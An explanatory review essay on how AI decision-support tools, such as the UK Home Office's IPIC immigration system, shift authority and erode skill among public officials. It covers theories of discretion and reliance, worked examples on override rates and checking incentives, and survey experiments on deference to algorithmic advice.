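# How AI decision support affects the authority and skill of public officials

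## Officials' discretion and the systems that advise them

Governments increasingly use software to help public officials make decisions in individual cases, such as who receives a benefit, which family a social worker visits first, or what happens next to someone without the right to stay in a country. The software may rank the cases, score them, recommend an outcome or write part of the file. An official with the legal power to decide then makes the decision. Researchers study how much judgement that official still exercises, whether the decisions get better or worse, and whether officials keep the skill to do the work without the software.

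The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses one such system, called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). In an explanation published by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office says business rules search the widest possible pool of records and identify a possible next immigration action for each person. Managers can narrow the pool to suit their priorities, and the system lists the results in order of priority. A member of staff then accepts the recommendation, if the action is appropriate, or rejects it. The Home Office sets no targets for acceptances or rejections.

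On paper, the officer decides whether to accept the tool's recommendation. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which the campaign group filed with the ICO in August 2025, challenges how the tool handles migrants' data. The group also argues that accepting a recommendation takes less work than rejecting one, and that a rejection stays open to change for longer than an acceptance. In a statement from Privacy International, lawyers for some of the people affected say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons. These claims all come from opponents of the tool. They suggest that officers have an incentive to accept recommendations, but do not show how often officers accept them or how often the accepted recommendations are wrong.

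### Discretion, authority and skill

The IPIC officer is a frontline official, meaning a public employee who decides individual cases, as caseworkers, judges, police officers and benefit assessors do. Discretion is the official's freedom to choose among lawful decisions in a particular case. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study done with Colorado's labor department, gives an example from unemployment insurance. An employer cuts a worker's pay from $35 an hour to $25, where the local rate for the job is $32 to $38, and the worker quits within a week. Whether the worker can claim benefits depends in part on whether the cut was "unreasonable". Under the state's guidance, the adjudicator is to consider whether the cut hit one person or everyone in the same class of job, whether other workers in the same position accepted it, the employer's finances,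 and the state of the economy. Two careful adjudicators could disagree about whether the cut was unreasonable and both stay within the law.

Lawmakers have little choice but to leave officials some discretion, because nobody can write instructions that cover every case an official will meet, and somebody has to interpret them. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) make this argument in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, drawing on Herbert Simon and Michael Lipsky, two classic scholars of administration.

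Decision support is any system that gives an official a score, recommendation, summary or draft while a human formally decides. It does not change who holds formal authority, the legal right to make the decision. But real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided, can move without any change in the law. If IPIC officers accepted nearly everything, much of the real authority would lie with whoever wrote the business rules and with the managers who narrow the pool. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of the 409 systems in Canada's federal AI register, draws on earlier research to make the same point, that algorithms in government often redistribute discretion among frontline staff, technical systems and managers, and seldom simply remove it.

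Deskilling occurs when using a decision support system reduces what a person or organisation can do without it. Skill lost because experienced staff retire or an agency cuts its training does not count. Afane and colleagues repeat the story of a researcher who asked a claims processor in California why he kept passing questions to senior colleagues. "I've only been here 17 years," he said, adding that the people who really knew the system had been there for 25. When a skill takes that long to build, its loss could also take years to appear, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon would not detect it.

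### Kinds of system and kinds of use

People call very different systems "AI". *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes, which can be reduced to three for most purposes.

Some systems apply fixed rules written by a programmer, such as the platforms that Florida, Texas and California use to check eligibility for benefits. When these systems go wrong, it is usually because someone coded the policy incorrectly. IPIC seems to be this kind of system, since the Home Office says the tool "is not trained". Some scholars would not call it AI.

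A statistical risk score comes from a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a method simple enough for experts to see which facts raise a score. Other scores come from models too complex for anyone to inspect this way, so auditors have to test them by comparing inputs with the resulting scores.

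An outside company usually trains a language model on huge amounts of general text, and an agency then adapts it to the job with instructions and documents. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside models, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues use a separate category for the newer agentic systems, which build on such models and carry out a series of actions by themselves.

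Older and newer advisory systems respond differently when a fact is missing. The legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s followed decision trees and stopped when the file lacked a required fact. Afane and colleagues gave four leading AI platforms Colorado's statutes and official guidance, then cases that lacked a fact needed to decide them under the law. The platforms should have held off and sought more information, but on average they did so 15% of the time and otherwise ruled on the claim. A procedure that made the model list what was missing before any ruling at least partly fixed this, reaching 89% accuracy across all the cases, including clear ones. But a newer system would mislead an official who has learned from an older one that an answer means the file is complete.

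How an agency uses a system matters at least as much as how the system works. Ranking cases determines which ones an official sees first, or sees at all, and officials cannot override a recommendation on a case they never see. Recommending an outcome gives the official a proposal to accept or reject, and that choice usually leaves a record. IPIC both ranks cases and recommends outcomes.

It is harder to tell how tools that draft text affect officials' discretion. The Home Office has two language-model tools for asylum claims, one that searches policy documents and one that summarises the claimant's interview. Every caseworker who decides claims was given the first in July 2025, and the second followed in April 2026, according to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. Neither tool recommends a decision. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based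 Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them find their way through interview records and policy. But a caseworker who reads the summary instead of the interview relies on whichever facts the summary includes. Illingworth reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. The department has not published its marking form, so it is hard to know how serious the failures were. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), the department's own experts checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July.

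Systems that decide on their own are not decision support, but they are a useful limiting case. Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud, and many lost wages or tax refunds before the errors came to light. Afane and colleagues date the case to 2015. South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting of applicants for a relief grant unconstitutional. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that the government has appealed.

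Much of the evidence on officials and their tools concerns rules and simple scores. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 of the most-cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and could not tell what kind of system 50 of them were about. Of the rest, 19 covered complex models trained for a single task, which typically produce a score or a yes-or-no answer, and 11 covered general-purpose systems such as language models. None covered agents. Selecting papers by citations favours older work, so the balance today is probably somewhat less lopsided.

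Findings about scores carry over to language models only under some conditions. The output has to be something an official can accept or reject, which a summary is not. It also has to be consistent, because people learn how much to rely on a tool partly by seeing it treat similar cases alike. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had off-the-shelf language models rank homeless households for help, and two runs of the same model could put the same households in markedly different orders. Finally, fluent written reasoning has to influence its reader about as much as a number does. This is doubtful, since Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a written explanation may persuade more than a score, even where it does not reflect what produced the output. Findings about backlogs, targets or the paperwork that a rejection brings should carry over better, since they have more to do with the office than with the tool.

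### Measuring reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) stress in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that neither guarantees the other. For example, an officer with a long queue may accept advice without much believing it.

An override is a decision by the official that departs from the system's output. The obvious way to check whether officials still use their judgement is to count overrides, and the count turns out to say very little. Two other measures do better, and both are conditional probabilities, meaning that each looks only at cases of one kind:

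- Over-reliance = P(official accepts | advice is wrong), the share of wrong advice that the official accepts.
- Under-reliance = P(official rejects | advice is right), the share of right advice that the official rejects.

Suppose a tool advises on 1,000 yes-or-no cases and is right in 800. Official A overrides 100 wrong recommendations. Rejecting a wrong answer in a yes-or-no case yields the right one, so A ends with 900 correct decisions. Official B overrides 100 correct recommendations and ends with 700. Official C overrides 100 recommendations at random. About 80 of those were correct and 20 wrong, so C ends with about 740.

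| | Official A | Official B | Official C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 100 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Right advice overridden | 0 of 800 | 100 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 70% | 74% |

All three have the same override rate, and an auditor who saw only that figure could not tell the best of them from the worst. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general version. For a tool that is right 80% of the time and an official who follows it 90% of the time, final accuracy can fall anywhere from 70% to 90%. If *a* is the tool's accuracy, *o* the over-reliance and *u* the under-reliance, then

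final accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

The example also gives a break-even point. Overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides hit wrong advice, and blind picking hits it one time in five. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, blind picking would hit it one time in twenty. The better the tool, the more discerning an official has to be before stepping in does any good. (Where there are more than two options, as with the length of a sentence, it is harder still, because an official can reject a wrong answer and put another wrong answer in its place.)

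Trust calibration is how closely an official's reliance on advice matches its reliability in each case. It is easy to confuse with compliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials. One group saw only an overall recommendation, while another also saw separate advice for each type of input, with explanations. The richer display raised the share of trials on which people relied on the AI appropriately from 61.8% to 66.9%, but people had simply followed it more often. Under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) fell from 32.2% to 22.6%, while over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 75% on the same measure.

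Even the conditional rates do not separate influence from coincidence, because an official who accepts wrong advice may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. Many experiments address this by having people answer, see the advice, and then answer again. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts reliance only where the first answer differed from the AI's, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise bases its measures on whether people kept or changed a first answer that conflicted with the advice. These narrower measures are not interchangeable with the simple rates above. Government records seldom contain a first answer, because officials usually see the recommendation from the start.

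The records also don't show which advice was wrong, and nobody may ever learn, for instance, whether a refused asylum seeker was telling the truth. Experimenters know the correct answer to every trial, but their choice of participants is a weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance properly, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers.

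No single kind of study avoids all of these problems, so it helps to separate four questions. The first is whether decisions changed when the system arrived. Answering it requires a comparison with what officials did, or would have done, without the system, and a high acceptance rate can't replace that comparison. The second is whether the decisions improved, which requires knowing or estimating what the right decisions were. The third is who controlled them. Answering it means looking beyond the person who signed to those who set the rules, ordered the queue and determined how hard it was to say no. The test of meaningful human involvement in laws on automated decisions is a version of this question. The fourth is what officials can still do unaided, which researchers can test directly by removing the system and watching them work.

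## Theories of how advice can shift authority and weaken skill

The debate about who controls officials' decisions predates AI decision support. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges make policy as well as carry it out. They have wide freedom in individual cases, and their decisions and routines add up to what the agency actually does. For example, a legislature may promise help to everyone who qualifies, but if clerks cope with long queues by turning away anyone with an incomplete form, the policy in practice is to help only qualified people whose forms are complete.

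Reformers keep trying to limit this discretion, but it survives, partly because no set of instructions covers every case. Lipsky added that some situations call for a response to the particular person, because the public wants compassion from a court as well as consistency. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them.

Adding rules doesn't necessarily reduce discretion, because staff who face too many rules have to choose which ones to apply, and may also work around them. Doctors at US veterans' hospitals resented a rule against treating outpatients, except people awaiting admission. They seem to have used the exception for patients they did not expect to admit. When the hospitals introduced a proper outpatient programme, pre-admission cases at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved straight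 into the new programme.

Lipsky's account suggests that officials might either rely on decision support or work around it. Officials with too many cases look for shortcuts, and accepting a tool's recommendation is one. But officials also guard their autonomy, and they could get around the tool much as the doctors got around the rule, for example by changing what they enter into it.

### From caseworkers to system designers

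Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that frontline officials in some agencies had lost almost all their discretion, and that the people who designed the computer systems had gained a new form of it. One of their two cases is the Dutch student grant, which officials once awarded largely on personal judgement. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

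The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it. Standard letters needed standard categories of case, which needed a standard assessment, which needed standard information from the student. By the early 1980s officers could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. By the turn of the century students were increasingly entering the data themselves.

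Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. At the last stage, programmers and legal staff decide what a vague term means when they turn it into code. They did this with the rules on students' travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. Such mistakes are harder to correct than a caseworker's. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, points out that an official can soften a rule for one person, but softening a coded rule requires redesigning the system.

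Decision support belongs to the middle of the three stages, screen-level bureaucracy. Bovens and Zouridis suggest in a footnote that this stage may be only the "third-best option". They base this on research in which expert systems made decisions more legally sound overall, but most of the remaining errors occurred where the system covered only part of the problem and civil servants relied on it too heavily.

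Their claim is limited to agencies that process thousands of similar cases under laws with an if-then structure. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Colorado's question of whether a pay cut was "unreasonable" doesn't have an if-then structure. Software was also not the only cause of the change in their two cases. Their other case is traffic fines, where Dutch law moved ordinary offences out of the criminal courts in 1990 and set fixed penalties. That would have removed much of the discretion even if clerks had done all the work by hand.

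### Curtailment and enablement

Researchers often describe the effect of technology on frontline discretion as either curtailment or enablement. On the curtailment view, software replaces officials' judgement or narrows their choices. On the enablement view, it gives officials better information and takes over routine work, which leaves them more time for difficult cases. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, find support for both views in earlier research and conclude that the effect depends heavily on the task.

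In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy sort tasks by how much discretion they need. They suggest automating tasks that need little, using predictions and decision support for tasks that need a moderate amount, and using software only to supply data and find patterns for tasks that need a lot. They use "artificial discretion" for software that carries out tasks requiring nontrivial decisions. They expect it to lower costs and sometimes improve decisions, but have serious concerns about fairness and about whether managers can control the systems.

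In *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*, Goldsmith and Yang (2024) offer the most optimistic theory. They describe a trade-off in which an agency can have more discretion only by accepting less accountability, and argue that AI could make more of both possible. An official could have more freedom if a supervisor could later check, across thousands of cases, whether similar people got similar treatment.

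The curve illustrates an argument and is not based on measurements, and the monitoring could easily have the opposite effect. A later paper by the same pair describes how commanders in Brazil's environmental police began to follow patrols through location data and dashboards. Officers said that when they set priorities, they then gave more weight to things the system could count, such as the number of patrols, and less to their own reading of the situation. Enablement also assumes that officials keep the time they save, which they won't if a manager responds to faster processing by doubling everyone's caseload.

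The curtailment view is mostly about how many outcomes an official can choose, and the enablement view is mostly about how much the official knows when choosing. A caseworker could easily end up with more information and fewer choices. *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles, found a similar split, in that technology may strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional values and those that depend on the relationship with the client.

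### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers one explanation, which doesn't depend on laziness or misplaced trust, for why an official who is free to reject advice would stop doing so. It models a boss who has the legal right to decide and a subordinate who may know more about the options. Either can make an effort to learn what each option would bring. If the boss has learned this, she chooses for herself. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough, because some of the options are terrible and she might pick one if she chose blindly.

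Let *E* be the chance that the boss is informed and *e* the chance that the subordinate is. The boss has real authority in a share *E* of cases, and the subordinate in a share (1 − *E*) × *e*. The same formula can be applied with an official as the boss and a decision support system as the subordinate. If the official studies 30% of files properly and the system has a useful answer 90% of the time, the official has real authority in 30% of cases and the system's owners in 63%. In the other 7%, nobody knows enough. If a backlog cuts the share of files she studies properly to 10%, the owners' share rises to 81%, even though the law and the software haven't changed. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent decisions among the factors that increase a subordinate's real authority.

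In their model, a subordinate gains from learning about the options only when the boss doesn't overrule the proposal, so a boss who knows everything discourages initiative. Giving the subordinate more authority encourages effort, but the boss loses some control.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to an organisation that can let either a person or an AI make a decision. The AI's choices may be closer to what the organisation wants, but a person has less reason to investigate a case if the AI will settle it anyway. Where the organisation needs that human effort, it is more likely to leave the decision with the person. It may also spend less on making the AI reliable, or adopt one that may be biased, because an official who expects the default answer to be poor has a reason to investigate.

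Few public agencies could defend buying a worse tool on purpose, because its errors would harm claimants whenever an official failed to check its advice. The result is more useful as a warning that an agency can't tell how accurate its final decisions will be by testing the tool alone.

### When a better tool leads to more mistakes

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. An official can check each recommendation before signing. Checking costs 5 in time and trouble and catches 70% of errors, and correcting an error is worth 100 to the official. The official can't tell beforehand which recommendations are wrong, so checking is worthwhile only if

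error rate × chance of catching an error × value of correcting it > cost of checking.

| Tool's error rate | Expected gain from checking | Does the official check? | Cases that end wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8.4 | Yes | 3.6% |
| 8% | 5.6 | Yes | 2.4% |
| 7% | 4.9 | No | 7% |
| 4% | 2.8 | No | 4% |
| 2% | 1.4 | No | 2% |

When the tool's error rate falls from 8% to 7%, the share of wrong decisions nearly triples, because officials stop checking the tool at an error rate of about 7.1%. The error rate then has to fall to about 2.1% before decisions are as accurate as they were just before checking stopped.

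More mistakes don't always make the agency worse off. At an 8% error rate, each case costs 5 for the check and an average of 2.4 for the errors that slip through, or 7.4 in all. At a 7% error rate with no checking, the errors cost 7.0 per case. If the full cost of an error is 100, the official was right to stop checking. But suppose a wrong refusal costs the claimant and everyone else 300, while the official still acts as if it cost 100. Stopping the checks then raises the total from 12.2 to 21 per case. The harm arises because a mistake costs the official less than it costs everyone together.

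The reversal depends on several assumptions, the most important being that checking is all or nothing. If the official reduces her checking gradually, so that the catch rate falls in proportion to the error rate, from 70% to about 61%, wrong decisions rise only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The assumption that all cases look alike matters almost as much. If the official can see that half the cases have a 12% error rate and the other half 2%, the average is still 7%, but she will check the risky half and 2.8% of decisions will be wrong.

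The official also has to know roughly how accurate the tool is and be free to stop checking. If the agency could enforce the same quality of check in every case, the better tool would reduce wrong decisions to 2.1%. Office procedures can also affect whether checking is worthwhile. If rejecting a recommendation meant extra paperwork, as Privacy International alleges of IPIC, and this lowered the value to the official of correcting an error by 15, to 85, checking would no longer be worthwhile even at an 8% error rate.

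Finally, the example assumes the catch rate stays at 70% even if the official has not checked anything lately. If it fell to 50% through lack of practice, checking would be worthwhile only above an error rate of 10%. The official would then not start checking again if the tool's error rate rose from 7% back to 8%.

### Losing the practice that supervision needs

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why that skill might fade. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But taking over requires skill, and physical skills deteriorate without practice. People who only monitor the system also lose knowledge of how the process behaves, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn by acting and seeing what happens.

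Monitoring a computer is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. If engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may have no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right.

The loss of skill can take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated system can draw on their experience of doing the work by hand, but their successors have no such experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

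Her examples come from industrial plants and aircraft. Caseworkers usually have hours or days to look at a file, while a pilot may have only seconds to act. An official who reads the whole file and reaches a view before seeing the recommendation is still practising. The argument applies best where officials see the recommendation first, or where software handles the easy cases that beginners used to learn on. Whether officials lose skill has to be measured, and the theory doesn't predict how fast they would lose it.

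If one system steers all officials towards the same answer, an agency could also lose some of the variety in its staff's moral outlooks, even if each official remains competent. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that public services benefit from this variety because staff with different outlooks correct and complement one another.

### Blame without control

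If real authority shifts but formal authority doesn't, the person who answers for a decision may have had little influence over it. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", a term that also gives the paper its title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

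One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators thought the valve had closed and made the accident worse, and much of the blame fell on them. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Elish put more weight on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

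Schmitz and Bryson describe an old bargain in which civil servants accept limits on their freedom to act and in return carry little blame, provided they follow the rules. An official who approves a computer's recommendations could have even less freedom and still get the blame, which would break that bargain.

Elish chose a few striking accidents, so we can't use her cases to estimate how often this happens. In government, blame could also go to a minister or a contractor, or an official could escape it by blaming the computer. Schmitz and Bryson argue that unclear responsibility results from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution, and is not an inevitable effect of AI. They say an agency can avoid it by keeping clear lines of human accountability and making sure staff can verify that the system works.

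### What each theory predicts

A high acceptance rate fits almost all of these theories, so researchers learn more when only the caseload grows or only the tool improves.

| Theory | What researchers should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline discretion (Lipsky) | Officials with the same tool use it differently, and some work around it | Officials decide similar cases alike soon after the tool arrives, even where they dislike its advice |
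| Discretion moves to designers (Bovens and Zouridis) | Outcomes shift when designers change a rule or threshold, and depend little on which official has the case | Outcomes still depend mainly on the official |
| Curtailment | Officials stop responding to relevant facts that the tool leaves out | They respond to those facts as much as before |
| Enablement | Officials spend the time they save on hard cases and decide them better | Caseloads grow to fill the time, or hard cases turn out no better |
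| Real authority follows information (Aghion and Tirole) | Officials accept more advice, right or wrong, when they are busier | Acceptance stays the same as workloads rise and fall |
| Better AI weakens effort (Athey and colleagues, and the checking example) | Officials check less as the tool improves, so final decisions improve less than the tool does | Officials check just as carefully with a better tool |
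| Loss of practice (Bainbridge) | Officials do worse without the tool the longer they have used it, and those who trained with it do worst | Long-term users do as well unaided as similar colleagues who never had it |
| Moral crumple zone (Elish) | After a failure, the official who signed gets most of the blame, even with little chance of spotting the error | Inquiries and courts mostly blame those who designed, bought or managed the system |

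## Experiments on how officials weigh algorithmic advice

Several of the theories predict how an official will decide when given a case file and a piece of advice. Researchers can simulate this decision in a survey. They write a short fictional case, called a vignette, randomly assign participants to different versions of it, and compare the answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to what changed between the versions.

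### Three Dutch experiments on dismissing a teacher

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested for automation bias, which is undue deference to automated advice despite contrary evidence. They also tested for selective adherence, which is following advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs or stereotypes.

Participants played members of a Dutch high school's board. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two, so each participant chose one to let go. Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents, so ordinary citizens could plausibly face this decision. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. One evaluation was positive, one mixed and one negative, and the scores were 4, 6 and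 8. The teacher with the 4 never had the negative evaluation, so anyone who followed the score had to go against the written evidence.

The researchers told about half the participants that an algorithm had produced the score, and the rest that consultants had. They told everyone the score was 95% accurate. Earlier experiments had usually compared people who saw an algorithm's advice with people who saw none, and a difference between those groups might arise with numerical advice from any source.

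In the first experiment, with 605 citizens in February 2020, 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% followed the consultants'. In the second, with 904 citizens a month later, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Across both experiments, they were 11.1% and 10.5%. The margin of error for this combined difference runs from about 2 percentage points less deference to the algorithm to about 4 points more, so the data rule out a large preference for algorithms but not a small one.

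About nine in ten people overrode the score, but they weren't necessarily right to. The case had no correct answer, and someone who believed the claim of 95% accuracy could reasonably have followed the score, so some of the overrides might be under-reliance.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname. For others, her surname was El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% followed the score against her when she had the Dutch name and 12.3% when she had the Moroccan name.

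This evidence is weak because the result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which the researchers had planned in advance, and not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.08). Most of the difference came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. The share following it rose from 6.2% to 12.9% in that group and from 10.6% to 11.6% in the algorithm group. The sample was too small to show that the two groups really differed, but the experiment still supports a claim about expert advice in general better than one about algorithms in particular. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) had reported a similar pattern with an algorithm. Lay participants followed a risk score more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

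The third experiment used the same task with 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021 and had different results. Only 4.8% followed the algorithm's score, compared with 8.6% who followed the consultants'. The effect of the surname also reversed. Among civil servants of Dutch descent, 8.3% followed the score against the teacher with the Dutch name and 5.0% against the teacher with the Moroccan name.

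### Why the civil servants answered differently

A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two surname results less than 1% of the time.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the main cause was the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch tax officials using a risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused many families, often with a migration background, of fraud. The government had resigned over it a few weeks before the survey. The vignette happened to resemble the scandal closely, and a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in government.

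If the scandal had put people off algorithms, it should have had less effect on those who knew little about government uses of algorithms. The researchers checked this by looking at the 498 civil servants who said they were unfamiliar with such uses. Among them, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But any gap is harder to detect in a smaller group. If the unfamiliar civil servants were split evenly between the two kinds of advice, the gap was about 2 points for them and about 5 points for the others, and the difference between those gaps could also be due to chance. People who follow news about algorithms may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

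There are at least two other explanations. Professional training might make civil servants less prejudiced than the public, though Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this because other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. The more serious alternative is that civil servants gave the answer they thought they ought to give. A panel linked to the Dutch government invited them to take part just after a scandal about this kind of discrimination. Officials who had become more careful would have given the same answer as those who had only learned what to say in a survey.

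The surname result doesn't settle the matter either. Civil servants were also less likely to follow the consultants' score when it counted against the teacher with the Moroccan name (7.1%, compared with 10.7% for the Dutch name), so suspicion of algorithms wasn't the only reason their answers changed. The scandal may have made them alert to discrimination, but they may also have wanted to look fair.

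The third experiment differed from the earlier ones in both its participants and its date. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) has the same problem in a national security setting, because it compares West Point cadets surveyed in 2025 with members of the public surveyed in 2022. A survey of Dutch civil servants from before the scandal would have helped a great deal. Without one, the scandal is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is not clearly better than the evidence that participants gave socially desirable answers.

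### Police officers and advice that matches their own judgement

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers, recruited in May and June 2021. Each officer received up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The officer had to help fence off the area and could go to one of two locations. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended a location, and the officers gave their views on this advice.

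Interviews with police officers had shown which location most of them would choose. After a cash machine robbery, for instance, they expected the offenders to drive off by the highway. The researchers then randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected location or the other one, and whether it gave a reason, such as that robbery suspects often flee by the highway.

Officers trusted the advice more when it matched professional judgement, by 0.38 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about a third of a standard deviation. Their average trust in advice that did not match was still above the scale's midpoint of 4, at 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. The paper's statement that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm what they already thought is therefore too strong.

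Whether officers followed matching advice more often is less clear, because the researchers tested this in two steps. Matching advice raised trust, and officers with more trust were more likely to follow the advice. Each extra point of trust was associated with 28% higher odds of following it (the chance of following divided by the chance of not following). If matching advice worked only through trust, a rise of 0.38 points would increase the odds by about 10%, which would raise the share who follow from 50% to 52%, for example. Matching advice could easily have had a larger effect in other ways, since an officer who already prefers the highway will go there whatever the system recommends.

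Selten and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, but it could also be good sense. An officer with sound reasons to expect a getaway by highway should trust a system less if it recommends a side road. To show bias, the researchers would need cases where officers rejected unexpected advice that was right, but their scenarios had no right answer. The experiment does count against the idea that officers accept whatever a computer recommends.

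Explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust. The best estimate was a rise of 0.13 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40, so a modest benefit remains possible. By contrast, in two experiments reported in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), explanations of any kind increased citizens' trust in the recommendations they received from a police system, perhaps because people like to see the authorities make an effort to explain.

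An explanation that raises officials' trust in right and wrong advice alike will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, as the richer display did in the experiment described earlier. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* that an explanation should ideally help an officer decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation, and that its value depends on the person, the task and the organisation. Measuring trust alone can't show whether an explanation helps officers make that decision.

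### Whether a score changes how people weigh risk

An official can also misuse accurate advice. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial has to estimate the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and then decide how much risk justifies taking away someone's liberty. A risk score is supposed to help only with the estimate. If it also changes how much weight the judge gives to risk, the people who introduced the score have changed policy without recommending any decisions.

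In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tried to separate the two effects. They recruited 2,140 lay people online in the United States. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the others considered applications for government home improvement loans, where the risk is that the borrower won't repay. Only some participants saw an algorithm's risk estimate, which was a percentage with no recommended decision.

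Within each group, a quarter of the participants predicted risk and the rest made decisions. Green and Chen separated these tasks because estimating risk might make people think about it more when making decisions. They used the average prediction for each defendant or applicant to estimate the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

In the loans experiment, the score made participants' predictions more accurate and much less pessimistic, lowering the average predicted risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. Participants still rejected about the same share of applications, 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference that could be chance. At the same perceived risk, participants who saw the score were much more likely to reject an applicant. When they put the risk at 30%, for example, the chance of rejection was 18.8%, compared with 8.7% without the score. Green and Chen's simulations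 suggest that the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only the predictions. When the simulations also included the change in how people weighed risk, the rate was 23.2%.

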